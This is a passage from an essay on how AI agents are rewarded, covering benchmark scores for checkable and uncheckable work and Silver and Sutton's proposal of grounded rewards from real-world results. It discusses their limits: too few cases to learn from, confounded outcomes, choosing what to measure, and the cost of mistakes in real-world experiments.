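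Hong and colleagues add that developers sometimes train models for ordinary benchmarks. Some of the gap between checkable and uncheckable work may therefore come from scores that are too high for checkable work and too insensitive for uncheckable work. These scoring problems can't explain the whole gap, because METR's staff looked at evaluations that models had designed and didn't find them useful, and better statistics wouldn't have changed that.

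### Rewards from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn from the measured consequences of their work instead of people's opinions of it. They call these measurements grounded rewards. A fitness agent could use heart rate, sleep and step count. A Spanish tutor could use exam results, and an agent that runs part of a business could use costs, sales or profit.

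One objection to ordinary human ratings is that people usually rate a plan before anyone has tried it. A manager who rejects an unusual but excellent marketing plan teaches the agent to stop proposing such plans, so the agent can't easily surpass the manager's judgment. TD-Gammon changed experts' minds about an opening move because it learned from the results of games rather than expert opinion. A human opinion can also be a grounded reward if it comes after the result, as when somebody eats a cake and says whether it was good.

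Learning from real-world results is already practical for some office work. To test whether a new page raises the share of visitors who register from 3% to 3.3%, a company needs about 50,000 visitors for each version, by a standard rule of thumb. A busy website may get that many in a day. But a company that buys one competitor a year will never have enough cases to learn from in this way. Its profit may also rise after a purchase because another competitor went bankrupt, so each result is hard to interpret. Sutton's temporal-difference method can spread a late reward over earlier steps, but it can't separate the effect of the purchase from everything else that happened that year.

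Somebody also has to choose what to measure. Heart rate and step count are reasonable guides to fitness, but an agent that relies on them might tell a user with an injured knee to keep walking. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network to combine many measurements into one reward, and adjusting the combination according to the user's feedback. The agent would then learn mostly from measurements, with a small amount of human judgment to keep them relevant. In a company, though, the sales department, the safety officer and the shareholders may give conflicting feedback, and no measurement can determine whose feedback should count for more.

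Mistakes in real-world experiments also have consequences. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games using only computing time, but an agent that learns to set prices by trying them on customers loses money on its worst guesses, and some of those customers won't come back.
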